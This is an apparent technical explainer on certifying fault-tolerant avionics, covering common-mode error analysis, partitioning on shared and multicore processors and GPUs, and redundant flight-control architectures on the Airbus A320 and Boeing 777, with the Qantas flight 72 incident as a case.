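Someone still has to decide whether the protection for each pair on the list is good enough, and authorities have differed on this. Manufacturers complained that these differences made authorities slow to accept each other's aircraft approvals. The hardest arguments were about fly-by-wire controls, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Specialists from the four authorities met between February 2022 and April 2025 to agree on a common approach, and Transport Canada's *Certification Management Team Secretariat Task Specific Team (CMTS TST)* gives 8 May 2025 as the date of approval.

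One recurring dispute was whether careful development is enough, or whether the design must also tolerate mistakes that remain afterwards. The Certification Management Team requires both error minimisation, which includes development assurance and makes such mistakes less likely, and error tolerance, which limits the harm they cause. A manufacturer therefore cannot answer a question about a shared mistake just by pointing to a level A development process.

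The team accepts that complete tolerance of development errors may be impractical in a complex system, and compares this with how particular risks are handled. On some aircraft, it is unavoidable that a fragment from one engine could reach another. Authorities accept such a layout if the manufacturer has taken every practical precaution and they agree with its justification for the remaining danger. For development errors, the manufacturer likewise has to list each remaining exposure and explain why no further protection is feasible.

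The team recommends a dedicated assessment early in the design to find the exposures. It can use fault trees whose basic events are mistakes, without probabilities. The team gives the example of an invented flap system with a command lane and a monitoring lane, each with its own processor. In one cut set, a software mistake in the command lane stops the flaps and another in the monitoring lane suppresses the warning. The team accepts this pair because the two programs do different jobs, were developed separately and run on different processors.

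Another cut set fails the test. A mistake in the monitoring lane's processor could prevent the flap brakes from releasing and also disable the monitor that should detect when the flaps are not moving. The tree shows two events, but one mistake can cause both, so the designers have to change the architecture. If an AltaRica model listed these two functions as separate components, the rule about different jobs would not have flagged them.

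#### Integrity and availability

The team wants manufacturers to examine wrong output and loss of function equally, and to avoid reducing the risk of one by raising the risk of the other. In the three-computer design in the AltaRica study, for example, one set of sensors feeds two of the computers. If those sensors give wrong data, both computers detect a disagreement and stop sending output, so a precaution against wrong output causes a loss of flight data. This would be unacceptable on a system where loss is also catastrophic.

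#### Whether a mitigation works

The team asks manufacturers to match each protection to the kind of mistake it must contain. For example, using different compilers for two lanes protects against a compiler error, but not against a mistake in the source code or requirements.

For a monitor, the manufacturer must show that the same mistake cannot affect more than one of the monitored function, the monitor and the monitor's response. It must also describe which errors the monitor catches and which it misses, given the thresholds, timing and phase of flight. The cross-check in the landing example did poorly on the first requirement before the redesign, because the altimeter that disturbed the beam function also controlled when the cross-check started.

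The team prefers protections at a high level of the design, such as a monitor of the aircraft's overall behaviour, because they tend to catch more kinds of mistake than a change to one piece of software. Each added protection makes the system more complex and can contain mistakes of its own, so the manufacturer has to assess it too.

#### Functional independence

Writing the same requirement once as text and once as a diagram does not make two functions independent. The team admits that it is hard to set clear criteria for how different the functions' intended behaviour must be, but gives examples of what helps: simpler behaviour, fewer sensors and a different way of handling signals. It considers a simpler, more limited backup an effective way to avoid repeating the main function's mistakes.

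The landing cross-check meets these criteria fairly well. It only compares positions and does not steer, and after the redesign it uses different sources for both position and height.

#### What remains a matter of judgement

The authorities agreed on the analysis and how to document it, but not on what counts as passing. They describe the assessment as "inherently subjective and guided by experienced judgment" and think they could not fully agree on its outcomes without being too prescriptive. Two authorities could therefore still reach different conclusions from the same analysis. The team advises manufacturers to show the assessment to their authority early, while the architecture is still easy to change.

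It also covers only mistakes in requirements, design and implementation, and leaves manufacturing errors for later work, although some of the authorities are increasingly worried about them. It takes no position on aircraft other than large aeroplanes. EUROCAE has published separate guidance, ED-334, on common mode analysis of the lift and thrust system in electric aircraft that take off vertically.

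Where no further protection is feasible, a manufacturer may cite service history, simplicity, extra testing or crew action to justify accepting the shared causes of failure that remain. The team treats these as supporting arguments, not as error tolerance. Service history is stronger evidence for widely used parts, such as the chips for a standard data link, than for whole systems. Simplicity counts only if tests and analysis can completely cover the part's behaviour. Extra testing can find more errors but is no substitute for tolerating the ones it misses.

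The team gives crew action the least credit because pilots would have to recognise an unforeseen fault and correct it in time. The A321 crew had thousands of feet to recover and about an hour to find the right switch, but a crew whose automatic landing drifts sideways at 50 feet in fog has a few seconds.

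## Partitioning functions that share a computer

When engineers find that two units share a power supply or an altimeter, they can often give each unit its own. Many airliners are nevertheless designed to run several functions on one computer. The computer's designers have to recreate inside it the separation that individual boxes used to provide.

### One computer per function, or one for several

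In a federated architecture, each function, such as the autopilot or flight management, has its own computer, often in two or more copies. Rushby (1999) wrote in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* that the major functions of a large airliner used up to 50 processors. These computers exchange data but share little else, so a software fault in one is unlikely to spread to the others.

Each of those computers adds cost, weight, heat and maintenance. Rushby also saw a safety problem in separating functions. The autothrottle controls thrust and the autopilot controls pitch, but a change in either affects both speed and flight path. With the two functions in separate computers, each kept disturbing the other, and designers compensated by adding modes that confused pilots.

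Integrated modular avionics (IMA) runs several functions on one computer system, with duplicate hardware in case a processor fails. The duplicate hardware does not protect the other functions from a faulty one, which can overwrite their memory, occupy the processor so long that they cannot run, or send commands to their actuators. Rushby attributes the loss of the Phobos 1 spacecraft to a keyboard buffer that overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function.

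Partitioning stops faults from spreading in these ways, but it does not protect a function against failure of the processor. That failure would disable the function even if nothing else ran there, so protecting against it requires a second processor.

Partitioning also allows programs on the same computer to have different assurance levels. A maintenance log that shares a computer with the autopilot would otherwise have to be at level A, because a mistake in the log could disable the autopilot. Partitioning lets the log stay at level D. Under the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), the partitioning software itself needs at least the highest level of any software it separates.

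Rushby recommends partitioning even between two level A functions. Showing that software does its job is easier than showing that it does nothing else, and a function that overwrites another function's memory may keep working normally itself.

### Rushby's criterion

Rushby proposed a "Gold Standard" for judging any partitioned computer. The computer should contain faults as effectively as an idealised system in which each partition has its own processor and devices, and all messages between partitions travel on dedicated lines.

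Nobody can test software on an idealised system, so he added a second version of the rule, which says that software in one partition must behave and perform the same regardless of the software in the others. A supplier can then test a function with the other partitions empty and expect the same results in the finished aircraft. Taken literally, this version would forbid useful communication, such as an autopilot responding to position estimates from another partition, so it needs an exemption for intended messages.

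The first version led Rushby to two requirements:

- Spatial partitioning: software in one partition cannot change another's software or private data, or command its private devices.
- Temporal partitioning: software in one partition cannot affect the service that another gets from shared resources, including how fast, how regularly and for how long it can use them.

### Protecting memory and devices

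A memory management unit (MMU) provides most of the spatial protection. This circuit checks every memory address a program uses against a table. The kernel, the small core of the operating system, sets up the table so that each partition can reach only its own memory. If a program tries to write elsewhere, the processor blocks the write and returns control to the kernel. When another partition's turn comes, the kernel saves the processor's registers and loads the next partition's registers and table. Ordinary programs run in a restricted mode that stops them from altering the table.

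The partitions also share the MMU. Rushby warns that radiation could flip one bit in its table and send all of a partition's writes into its neighbour's memory. Where designers can choose the MMU, he advises one that either tolerates faults or only checks addresses without translating them, so that it takes two faults to break the protection.

The same table can protect devices, since most processors control a device by writing to particular memory addresses. If several partitions need one device, a separate partition manages it and passes on only permitted commands. The Clementine spacecraft had no such control on one of its buses. According to Rushby, a software fault sent garbage over that bus, and an attached device treated it as a command to fire all the thrusters.

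Some devices use direct memory access (DMA) to copy data into memory without involving the processor. These transfers may bypass the MMU, so faulty software could direct a camera to write its next image over the autopilot's data. Rushby's remedies include hard-wiring some of the device's address lines so that it can reach only its own partition's memory, and putting the device on a private bus, with a block of memory between that bus and the main one.

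Partitions exchange messages through ports that the integrator sets up in advance. In the simplest scheme, the kernel copies a message from the sender's memory into the receiver's. Each pair of partitions needs its own buffer, or one sender could overwrite another's message. The receiver must read whatever has arrived and continue without waiting for an answer, because a faulty sender might never give one.

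The receiver therefore has to know whether a value is still good. Rushby describes a proposal by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz in which the sender attaches an expiry time to each value. If engine oil temperature can change by at most 1 percent of its range per second, and the receiver needs it to within 0.5 percent, an exact reading is good for half a second.

### A schedule in which one partition overruns

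For temporal partitioning, the usual method is to give each partition a fixed window in a repeating schedule. Suppose one processor core in the invented airliner repeats this 50-millisecond schedule:

- 0 to 10 ms: steering, in which the autopilot calculates control movements (needs at most 7 ms)
- 10 to 35 ms: the neural network's position estimate (normally needs 18 ms)
- 35 to 45 ms: a maintenance log (needs 8 ms)
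- 45 to 50 ms: the kernel's own work

Each steering command is due within 10 ms of the start of its cycle, so the second is due at 60 ms. In the first cycle, a bug in the image-handling software makes the position estimate take 40 ms.

| | Each program runs until it finishes | Fixed windows |
|---|---|---|
| Position estimate | 10 to 50 ms | 10 to 35 ms, unfinished |
| Maintenance log | 50 to 58 ms | 35 to 43 ms |
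| Next steering calculation | 58 to 65 ms | 50 to 57 ms |
| Deadline at 60 ms | Missed by 5 ms | Met with 3 ms to spare |

With fixed windows, the kernel sets a timer before it lets a function use the processor. At 35 ms the timer interrupts the position estimate and returns control to the kernel. Even if the estimate were stuck in an endless loop, the steering command would still be ready at 57 ms, whereas without windows it would never be ready.

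The autopilot gets no new position in that cycle and has to use an older one. At 70 metres per second the aircraft travels 3.5 metres in 50 ms, so one missing estimate does little harm. A long series of missing estimates is a loss of the function, and the crew has to be told.

Health monitoring responds to events such as a partition overrunning its time window, using rules that the integrator sets beforehand. The kernel might notify the partition of the overrun or restart it in the next window.

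A timer alone does not guarantee the deadline. If the camera keeps copying images into memory during the steering window, the steering program has to wait for memory. If this makes it take 50% longer, it needs 10.5 ms and misses the deadline. With fixed windows, Rushby therefore allows DMA transfers and device interrupts only if they belong to the running partition. Other devices have to wait until their own partition checks them.

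Computers that share a data bus have a similar problem. A faulty computer that transmits constantly, known as a babbling idiot, can block all the others. Rushby's solution is to put a guardian device between each computer and the bus. If the computers transmit on a timetable, the guardian has its own copy of it and its own clock, and lets the computer transmit only in its allotted slots. The guardian must fail independently of the computer. In one design, the Time-Triggered Architecture, the guardian took its timing signals from the computer it guarded. If the computer lost the correct time, the guardian's timing was wrong too, and the computer could briefly transmit at the wrong moments.

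### What ARINC 653 and DO-297 cover

ARINC 653 specifies the services an operating system provides to software on a shared computer, which suppliers need to know when they write that software. According to *Beyond Source Compatibility* (2026), work on the standard began in 1990 and Part 1 appeared in 1997. Part 1 defines the calls that software uses to manage partitions, processes, time, memory, communication and health monitoring. It supports applications up to level A and leaves the implementation of the calls to the operating system's supplier.

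ARINC 653 has two layers of scheduling. The operating system gives each partition its time windows, and each partition divides its windows among its own processes. The processes in one partition share memory and have no protection from each other. If the image-handling code and the neural network run in the same partition, a fault in that code can corrupt the network's stored weights.

An operating system can provide every ARINC 653 call and still partition badly, because the standard defines an interface, not how well the implementation behind it isolates partitions. Conformity does not show that the processor is free of flaws, that the integrator has restricted DMA or that the time windows are long enough. Rushby mentions processors that an ordinary program could halt with a single instruction, and a list of 102 bugs reported in Intel's 80x86 processors up to 1995. He also criticises the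 standard for covering only the mechanics of system calls and leaving fault tolerance to each function's designers.

DO-297, which the US avionics standards body RTCA published in 2005, divides the work of demonstrating safety among companies. The platform supplier shows that the computer keeps partitions apart, each application supplier shows that its function works on that computer, and the integrator shows that the platform and applications work together as configured. Authorities can accept each piece separately. If the partitioning is sound, a supplier who changes the maintenance log does not have to verify the autopilot again.

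The FAA adapted its definition of robust resource partitioning from DO-297 and a companion document to the software standard. Under this definition, a partition cannot contaminate the storage that other partitions use for code, data, input or output, or consume more than its allocation of shared resources. A failure of hardware that only one partition uses cannot harm the other partitions.

### Showing that partitioning works

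Engineers start with an analysis that lists everything the partitions share, including registers, caches, timers, buses and the kernel's tables, and explains what stops one partition from affecting another through each item. The list is only as accurate and complete as the processor's documentation, in which Rushby found frequent errors and omissions.

Engineers can test Rushby's second criterion directly. They first run the steering software with the other partitions empty and record its outputs and timing. They then fill those partitions with hostile programs that write to every address, never give up the processor and flood every port. The steering software must give the same outputs at the same times as before. Even a severe test covers only the kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought of.

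A formal proof can cover every sequence of instructions in a mathematical model of the computer. Di Vito (1998), in *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics*, started from a property called noninterference, which computer security researchers had defined to keep secrets. If user u must not influence user v, then

O(⟦w⟧, v) = O(⟦P(w, u)⟧, v).

Here w is a sequence of instructions, ⟦w⟧ is the state of the system after they run, P(w, u) is w without u's instructions, and O picks out the part of the state that v can see. The equation means that v sees the same thing whether or not u's instructions run.

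This requirement is too strict for an aircraft, where partitions send each other messages. Di Vito therefore compared the shared computer with an imaginary federated system that runs the same applications. Partitioning holds if the shared computer can produce only behaviour that the federated system could also produce. He wrote the model in PVS, a language and tool for machine-checked proofs, and applied it to a basic design, a design with shared resources, a design with messages between partitions, and a minimal kernel.

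He also required the kernel's access control to be complete (no software can bypass it), tamper-proof (no software can alter the kernel), and assured to the level of the whole computer. His model covers memory but not time, so it could not show that the steering command meets its deadline. A proof about a model applies to a real computer only as far as the model matches the computer's hardware and code, and analysis and testing have to establish that match.

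### Several cores at once

On a single core, fixed windows work because only one partition runs at a time. Most modern processors have several cores, which can run partitions at the same time but share memory, the connections to it and often a cache (a small, fast store for recently used data). Rapita Systems, which sells multicore verification tools, points out that DO-178C, DO-297 and ARINC 653 were all written with single-core processors in mind.

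Suppose the steering program has a 10 ms window and needs 7 ms to run, 4 of which it spends waiting for memory. If traffic from another core doubles those waits, the program needs 11 ms. The kernel then stops it to protect the other partitions from an overrun, although the program contains no fault and the delay came from the other core.

EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) and the FAA's 2024 circular address this problem. Each offers an acceptable way to comply, but not the only one. Green Hills Software, an operating system supplier, calls the two documents substantially identical in its *AC 20-193 Overview* and traces both to CAST-32A, a 2016 position paper.

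The FAA defines an "interference channel" as any property of the platform through which programs may interfere with one another. The applicant must identify these channels and verify that the chosen protection works. For software at level A or B, the applicant must also show that total demand does not exceed the processor's capacity when everything runs at once, and must provide a way to detect and contain processor failures, which may be a "safety net" outside the processor. If no software on the processor is above level C and the safety analysis does not require robust partitioning, the applicant can skip the interference analysis but must then test all the software together.

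Robust time partitioning on several cores means that no partition exceeds its allotted execution time, whether the other cores are idle or all busy. An applicant who has verified both this and robust resource partitioning may separately test each application and measure its longest execution time. Otherwise, any software still exposed to interference needs testing on the real processor with all the other software running. The FAA prefers the real processor to a simulation because the internal mechanisms that cause interference are proprietary.

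The circular does not cover systems that move software between cores during operation, or cores that run several threads at once. Researchers are still working on the connections between cores. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026), for example, describes a method that divides access to shared buses into time slices, much as a kernel divides a processor's time.

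### What a partition can and cannot contain in a neural network

Partitioning works on a neural network much as it works on other software. The MMU blocks the software that runs the network from writing outside its own memory, and the timer stops that software if it runs too long. A simple frozen network like the one used here performs the same operations on every image, so a large overrun probably comes from the surrounding code or from interference. Partitioning also prevents a fault in the maintenance log from altering the network's weights.

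None of these mechanisms helps if the network misreads snow at the runway's edge and places the aircraft thirty metres to one side of its true position. The network still finishes on time, stays within its own memory and sends a correctly formatted number through a permitted port, and the autopilot steers by that number. A range check at the port might reject an offset of three kilometres but not one of thirty metres, which is ordinary during an approach.

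The system still meets Rushby's criterion, because a network on its own computer would have sent the same wrong number over its own cable. Rushby notes that designers of federated systems also have to make the receiving function detect and tolerate faulty data. Di Vito's model likewise permits one partition to influence another through an authorised message. Catching the error requires a separate check on the output that uses information from outside the network.

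Partitioning cannot justify a lower assurance level for the network. The maintenance log can be at level D because the autopilot uses no data from it. The autopilot does use the network's position estimate, so an error in that estimate can contribute directly to a catastrophic failure condition, whichever partition the network runs in. Two networks in separate partitions of one computer are not independent either, since they share the processor and may make the same mistake about the snow.

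### Graphics processors and other accelerators

A large network often needs more computing power than an ordinary processor can provide. The usual choice outside aviation is a graphics processor (GPU), a chip with hundreds or thousands of small processing units that work in parallel. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a joint project of EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural networks for aircraft. Daedalean's networks needed 2 to 5 trillion simple operations per second for each camera. An appendix published in 2024 explains why the company prefers FPGAs, chips whose circuits the designer configures, to GPUs.

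Its main objection is that GPU makers rarely publish lists of known faults and treat the details of scheduling and resource allocation as trade secrets. Daedalean signed legal agreements and reverse-engineered part of one driver, but still could not get enough information for more than a basic safety analysis. One AMD chip needs about 650 kilobytes of the manufacturer's own binary code, which controls power management and scheduling, among other things.

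Other objections concern timing. The hardware assigns work to processing units at run time, whereas the multicore guidance assumes a fixed assignment. The chip may change its clock speed and voltage in response to temperature. Manufacturers sell chips with faulty regions switched off, so two chips sold as the same product can route data differently and differ in timing. A GPU can also use the main memory bus independently and slow the processor's access to memory, which could delay the steering program in the earlier example.

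Cima and colleagues also argue that engineers could build a good timing model by measuring a small number of simple programs, because the units in one group usually run the same program nearly in step. The appendix describes compliance with the multicore guidance as hard but not infeasible. It gives the view of a company that had already chosen another kind of chip, and it quotes a draft of EASA's guidance rather than the final text.

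It is also unclear how far the final guidance applies to graphics processors. The FAA exempts interactions between cores linked only by conventional avionics databuses, and it counts graphics processors controlled by another core as part of this category. However, the exemption does not cover shared memory, so a graphics processor that shares memory with the main processor does not obviously qualify.

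#### Measurements of GPU isolation

In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) measured how well NVIDIA's own mechanisms separate two networks on one GPU. They first found the highest rate at which each of six image-recognition networks could run without a late result. They then ran two copies of the network, keeping one at that rate while gradually speeding up the other, and counted how often the first copy's results were late.

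| Mechanism | What it divides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Nothing strictly; it lets programs run side by side | Fewer late results than plain sharing for larger networks, but no true isolation |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Processing units and memory, in hardware | Almost no late results for a medium-sized network, some for a large one at high rates |
| Green Contexts | Processing units only | Poor on a small board short of power, close to MIG on a larger board |

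In the Green Contexts result, two networks slowed each other through a shared power limit, even though each had its own processing units. On the small board, a Jetson Orin Nano, the networks together drew about 20 watts, the board's limit, and the clock speed dropped to roughly half. On a board with a 50-watt limit, with the same number of units per network and the same clock speed, the interference almost disappeared. A list of interference channels that included only memory, caches and buses would have missed the power limit. Heat can also couple programs, and *Thermal Modeling and Optimal Allocation of Avionics Safety-critical Tasks on Heterogeneous MPSoCs* (2025) combines avionics time windows with temperature management on chips that mix processor types.

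Dividing a GPU also slows networks down. On the small board, a medium-sized network processed 58 images per second with the whole GPU and 35 with half of it.

These tests are useful for finding interference but far too small to demonstrate its absence. Martín and colleagues confirmed each network's maximum rate with three batches of 1,000 images. Even if none of the 3,000 results were late, the true rate of late results could still be about one in a thousand. Martín and colleagues also judged isolation only by counting late results, so the tests do not show whether a faulty program could corrupt another's memory.

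*Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025) confirms that Green Contexts do not partition the memory channels. Software can confine a program to particular channels, but this requires modifying the program, and much machine-learning code for GPUs is closed-source. Another option is a chip built for predictable timing. *Work-in-Progress* (2024) describes one for neural networks, with its own compiler, but notes that predictable designs have so far been much slower than GPUs.

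On this evidence, a designer would do better not to share a GPU between critical functions. The landing network could have its own accelerator and memory, connected to the autopilot's computer by a conventional databus. This brings back the weight and cost of a separate box for one function, but removes the shared memory and power through which the network could delay the steering.

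## Choosing a redundant architecture

Designers add channels to keep a landing going if the landing network's computer stops, and to catch a wrong position. Giving the network a separate computer does not achieve either. A channel is a computer, with its own power and its own input and output circuits, that does the job or checks another channel doing it. An arrangement that works well when a channel stops can work badly when a channel sends a wrong value.

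| Arrangement | One channel stops | One channel sends a wrong value | All channels share an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical duplex: one channel in control, a copy on standby | The standby takes over | The aircraft follows the wrong value unless the channel detects its own fault | Both fail |
| Command and monitor pair: one channel acts, the other checks it | The pair shuts down | The pair shuts down | The channels agree, and the wrong value gets through |
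| Three channels with voting | The other two continue | The other two outvote it | The wrong value wins the vote |
| Dissimilar channels, in a pair or a vote | As above | As above | The channels disagree, provided the error does not recur in the other design |
| Simple backup behind the main system | The backup takes over if the whole main system stops | No help until the crew or a monitor disconnects the main system | The backup still works if it shares nothing with the main system |

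When two channels disagree, the disagreement alone is not enough to identify the faulty one, but with three, the channel that differs from the other two is usually at fault. Sklaroff's *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* describes requirements that reflect this limit. The Shuttle's computers had to detect every failure affecting a flight-critical function as long as more than two were running. A voting set can also shrink as channels fail. NASA's *Airborne Advanced Reconfigurable Computer System (ARCS)* study defined a computer that drops from three channels to two and then to one, and restores a channel if its fault was temporary.

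### The same channels, combined differently

Suppose a channel stops at a rate of 9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour and sends a wrong value at 10⁻⁵ per hour, for a total failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. Suppose also that channels fail independently and the comparison never fails. With these invented rates, the results for a one-hour flight are as follows.

| Arrangement | Output lost | Wrong output, undetected |
|---|---|---|
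| One channel | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Identical duplex | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Comparing pair | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Two-out-of-three vote | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Two comparing pairs, one on standby | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ |

The comparing pair shuts down if either channel fails in any way, so it loses its output about twice as often as a single channel. It passes on a wrong value only if both channels are wrong by matching amounts, which happens at a rate of at most 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵. The vote stops only when two of its three channels have failed. There are three ways to pick those two, so the loss rate is 3 × (10⁻⁴)². For the same reason, the vote can produce up to three times as many wrong outputs as the pair, but it loses its output nearly 7,000 times less often.

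Which of these matters more depends on the failure condition. For landing guidance at 300 feet, a shutdown in one flight hour out of 5,000 is mostly a nuisance. But if the hazard assessment classed a loss in the last ten seconds before touchdown as hazardous, the designers would need a third channel or a second pair. The pair has about a 6 × 10⁻⁷ chance of shutting down in those ten seconds, which exceeds the limit of 10⁻⁷.

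Shared errors eliminate the differences in the right-hand column. If one error in a hundred is shared, as assumed earlier, the pair and the vote both pass on wrong values at about 10⁻⁷ per hour.

### Airbus: pairs with spares

Losing all flight control is catastrophic, and so is a control surface that moves by itself. A fly-by-wire airliner therefore needs both availability and integrity. Airbus chose the arrangement in the last row of the table for the A320, certified in 1988. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (2001) describes this arrangement. Briere, Favre and Traverse wrote the paper as engineers at Aerospatiale, the French company that designed the system.

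The A320 has five flight control computers and can fly safely on one. Each computer has a command channel, which drives a control surface, and a monitor channel, which computes where the surface should be and compares this with where it is. Each channel has its own processor, memory, power supply and software. If their results diverge, either channel can open relays that disconnect the computer from the rest of the aircraft, and another computer, already running, takes over almost at once. The aircraft also has a mechanical backup for the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser, which works without electronics because the designers kept the aircraft stable enough to fly without artificial stabilisation.

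The five computers are of two types:

- Two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which Thomson-CSF built around the Motorola 68010 processor.
- Three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs), which SFENA and Aerospatiale built around the Intel 80186.

The ELACs and SECs have different functional specifications, and the SECs run simpler control laws. Within each type, the command and monitor channels also have different software, so the aircraft carries four programs. The different software in the two channels makes it less likely that one mistake will move a control surface unnoticed, and the differences between the ELACs and SECs make it less likely that one mistake will shut down every computer.

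*Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, says that the two channels inside a computer have hardware of basically the same design. This is enough for random faults, but a flaw in the chip's design could cause matching errors in both channels, although their different programs make this less likely. The other type of computer would not help if the errors matched, because it takes over only after the active pair has detected a disagreement.

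Traverse and colleagues report two flights that needed the second type of computer, and conclude that the dissimilarity is "fully justified". On an A320, the air conditioning failed and the heat disabled both ELACs, apparently because one batch contained a component that did not meet its specified temperature range. On an A340, an unusual hardware failure of a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. Both cases are evidence that dissimilarity improves availability. They provide little evidence about how well different programs protect integrity, because neither involved a software mistake or an undetected wrong output.

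A monitor's failure can be latent, so the computers test themselves whenever someone powers up the aircraft, at least once a day. Suppose, along with the invented rates above, that a monitor fails undetected at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. With daily tests, the average chance that it has already failed is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplying this by the command channel's rate of wrong output gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, twelve times the figure for two matching errors. Weekly tests would raise the result to about 8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

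### Boeing: voting at two levels

The 777, Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, relies on voting. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes triple redundancy in computing, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths as central to the design. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) describes how a command reaches a control surface.

Four mainly analogue units, the actuator control electronics (ACEs), measure the positions of the pilots' controls and send them over three data buses to three primary flight computers. Each computer has three processing lanes that calculate the same commands, and one lane, the master, transmits them. If one lane's output is wrong, the other two mark it as failed. Each computer then compares its own command for an actuator with those from the other two computers and sends the middle value to the ACEs, which drive the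 actuators.

FlightGlobal reports that a computer keeps running with two lanes but shuts down if it loses another. If all three computers fail, the ACEs switch to a direct mode, in which they move the surfaces directly in response to the pilots' controls. Pilots can also select this mode with a switch. Steel cables still connect the control wheels to two spoiler panels, and the pitch trim levers operate the stabiliser mechanically.

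Published descriptions differ on how alike the lanes are. Bartley calls them identical, while FlightGlobal describes three different sets of microprocessors. *Dependable Systems* (2010), a set of lecture slides from the Hasso Plattner Institute, gives 132,000 lines of Ada code per computer and a different compiler for each lane. In the newsgroup post *Ada / Boeing 777* (1996), Garlington, a Lockheed engineer, recalls one source code compiled for three kinds of processor. These accounts are consistent if "identical" refers to the calculations and not the chips.

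On that reading, the lane vote protects against a flawed processor or compiler. A mistake in the common source code or requirements would pass both votes, and the direct mode would help only after a pilot noticed the problem and used the switch. Garlington doubted that separately written programs would have added much protection, and experiments have since addressed that question. With a single program, Boeing also has only one body of code to verify and update. The four ACEs are identical too. The normal and direct modes both depend on them, so an error common to all four could disable both modes, which is why the mechanical controls still serve a safety purpose.

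### Setting the threshold

Healthy channels rarely produce exactly the same number, because their sensors have tolerances and their clocks are not synchronised. Engineers therefore treat a difference as a fault only if it exceeds a threshold for a set confirmation time. Briere and colleagues explain that these limits must be wide enough to avoid unwanted disconnections and tight enough for the aircraft to tolerate any error that stays within them.

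Suppose two healthy landing channels compare their sideways positions 20 times a second, and the difference follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The difference would exceed a threshold of 3 metres by chance about three times a minute, and a threshold of 5 metres about once every 1,450 minutes. But with the higher threshold, the aircraft must be able to land safely with an undetected error of up to 5 metres. Requiring three excesses in a row removes many of the remaining false alarms but delays the reaction to a real fault by a tenth of a second. The calculation treats successive comparisons as independent, but real sensor errors are correlated over time, so engineers have to check the settings against recorded data.

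Choosing the middle of three values avoids some of this difficulty. In Bartley's example, a radio altimeter reads 500 feet when the aircraft is at 200. If the other two read 200 and 203, the middle value is 203 and the faulty reading has almost no effect, whereas an average would give 301. Once only two altimeters are left, a threshold is necessary, and the 777's computers discard both readings if they differ by more than a preset amount.

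### Different values to different receivers

Bartley writes that taking the middle value ensures that each ACE gets identical commands from all three computers. This is true only if every computer has received the same three values. A transmitter with a weak signal can break this assumption, because one receiver may read a marginal voltage as a 1 and another as a 0, which engineers call a Byzantine fault. If that bit represents 256 feet of altitude, one channel could read 200 feet and the other 456. The two channels of a command and monitor pair would then disagree and shut down, even though both calculated correctly.

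The receivers can solve this by exchanging the values they received. With three receivers, all have the same list, for example 200, 456 and 200, and all choose 200. If the altimeter is working correctly and one receiver passes on false values, the other two still have two correct readings each. The exchange fails with only two receivers, because a receiver that reads 200 and gets a report of 456 from the other cannot determine whether the altimeter or the other receiver is at fault.

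The problem became prominent through work on SIFT, an experimental aircraft computer described in *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control* (1978). Three members of the SIFT team, Pease, Shostak and Lamport, proved in 1980 that tolerating m such faults takes at least 3m + 1 participants if they can misreport each other's messages. Tolerating one fault therefore takes at least four participants, such as the altimeter and its three receivers, so three computers that only exchange values among themselves are too few.

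### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. According to an early account from the investigators, quoted by Cousot (2009), the first fault occurred in one of the aircraft's three air data and inertial reference units, which supply the flight control computers with data such as speed, attitude and angle of attack. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew flew by hand. About two minutes later the aircraft pitched sharply nose-down, then did so again a few minutes later. More than a hundred people were injured, many of them thrown against the ceiling.

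The Australian Transport Safety Bureau explained the cause in its 2011 final report. The faulty unit sent brief spikes of wildly wrong values and labelled them as valid. For angle of attack, the computers normally averaged the readings from the first two units. If either differed too much from the middle value of all three, the computers ignored the new readings and held the last good average for 1.2 seconds. They rejected a unit for the rest of the flight only if its reading stayed wrong for more than a second, and these spikes were shorter.

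When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers went back to the current readings. If a second spike was present at that moment, its value entered the calculation. The computers then behaved as though the aircraft was close to a stall and pushed the nose down, even though the other two units had been sending correct data throughout.

On the Lufthansa A321 in 2014, two frozen sensors outvoted a good one, but here only one source was bad, and the aircraft had enough good data to ignore it. The weakness was in the rule for combining the readings. Using the middle of the three values at every step would have kept out a spike in any single reading. Adding more computers that followed the same rule would have given little protection, because they would all have received the same spikes.

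Ordinary testing was unlikely to find the weakness, because only two spikes with a particular spacing triggered it. The investigators knew of no other pitch-down of this kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Hecht (2008) argues for giving the software that manages redundancy its own criticality levels and breaking its most critical functions down into testable requirements. A requirement to test repeated spikes at every spacing up to a few seconds would have covered this case, but someone would have had to anticipate that repeated spikes could matter.

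### The costs of dissimilarity

Airbus uses dissimilarity in addition to rigorous software development, not as a reason to relax it. Briere and colleagues call dissimilarity an additional precaution, and Traverse and colleagues say the software is developed to level A. At the illustrative costs given earlier, four level A programs cost 200 units instead of 50. Engineers also have to repeat much of the work whenever a control law changes.

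Keeping the designs different also takes effort. Airbus used to let the two computer teams choose their components independently and relied on them to choose differently. As the number of chip suppliers fell, the teams became more likely to pick the same part. They now agree on which components each will use so that the designs stay different.

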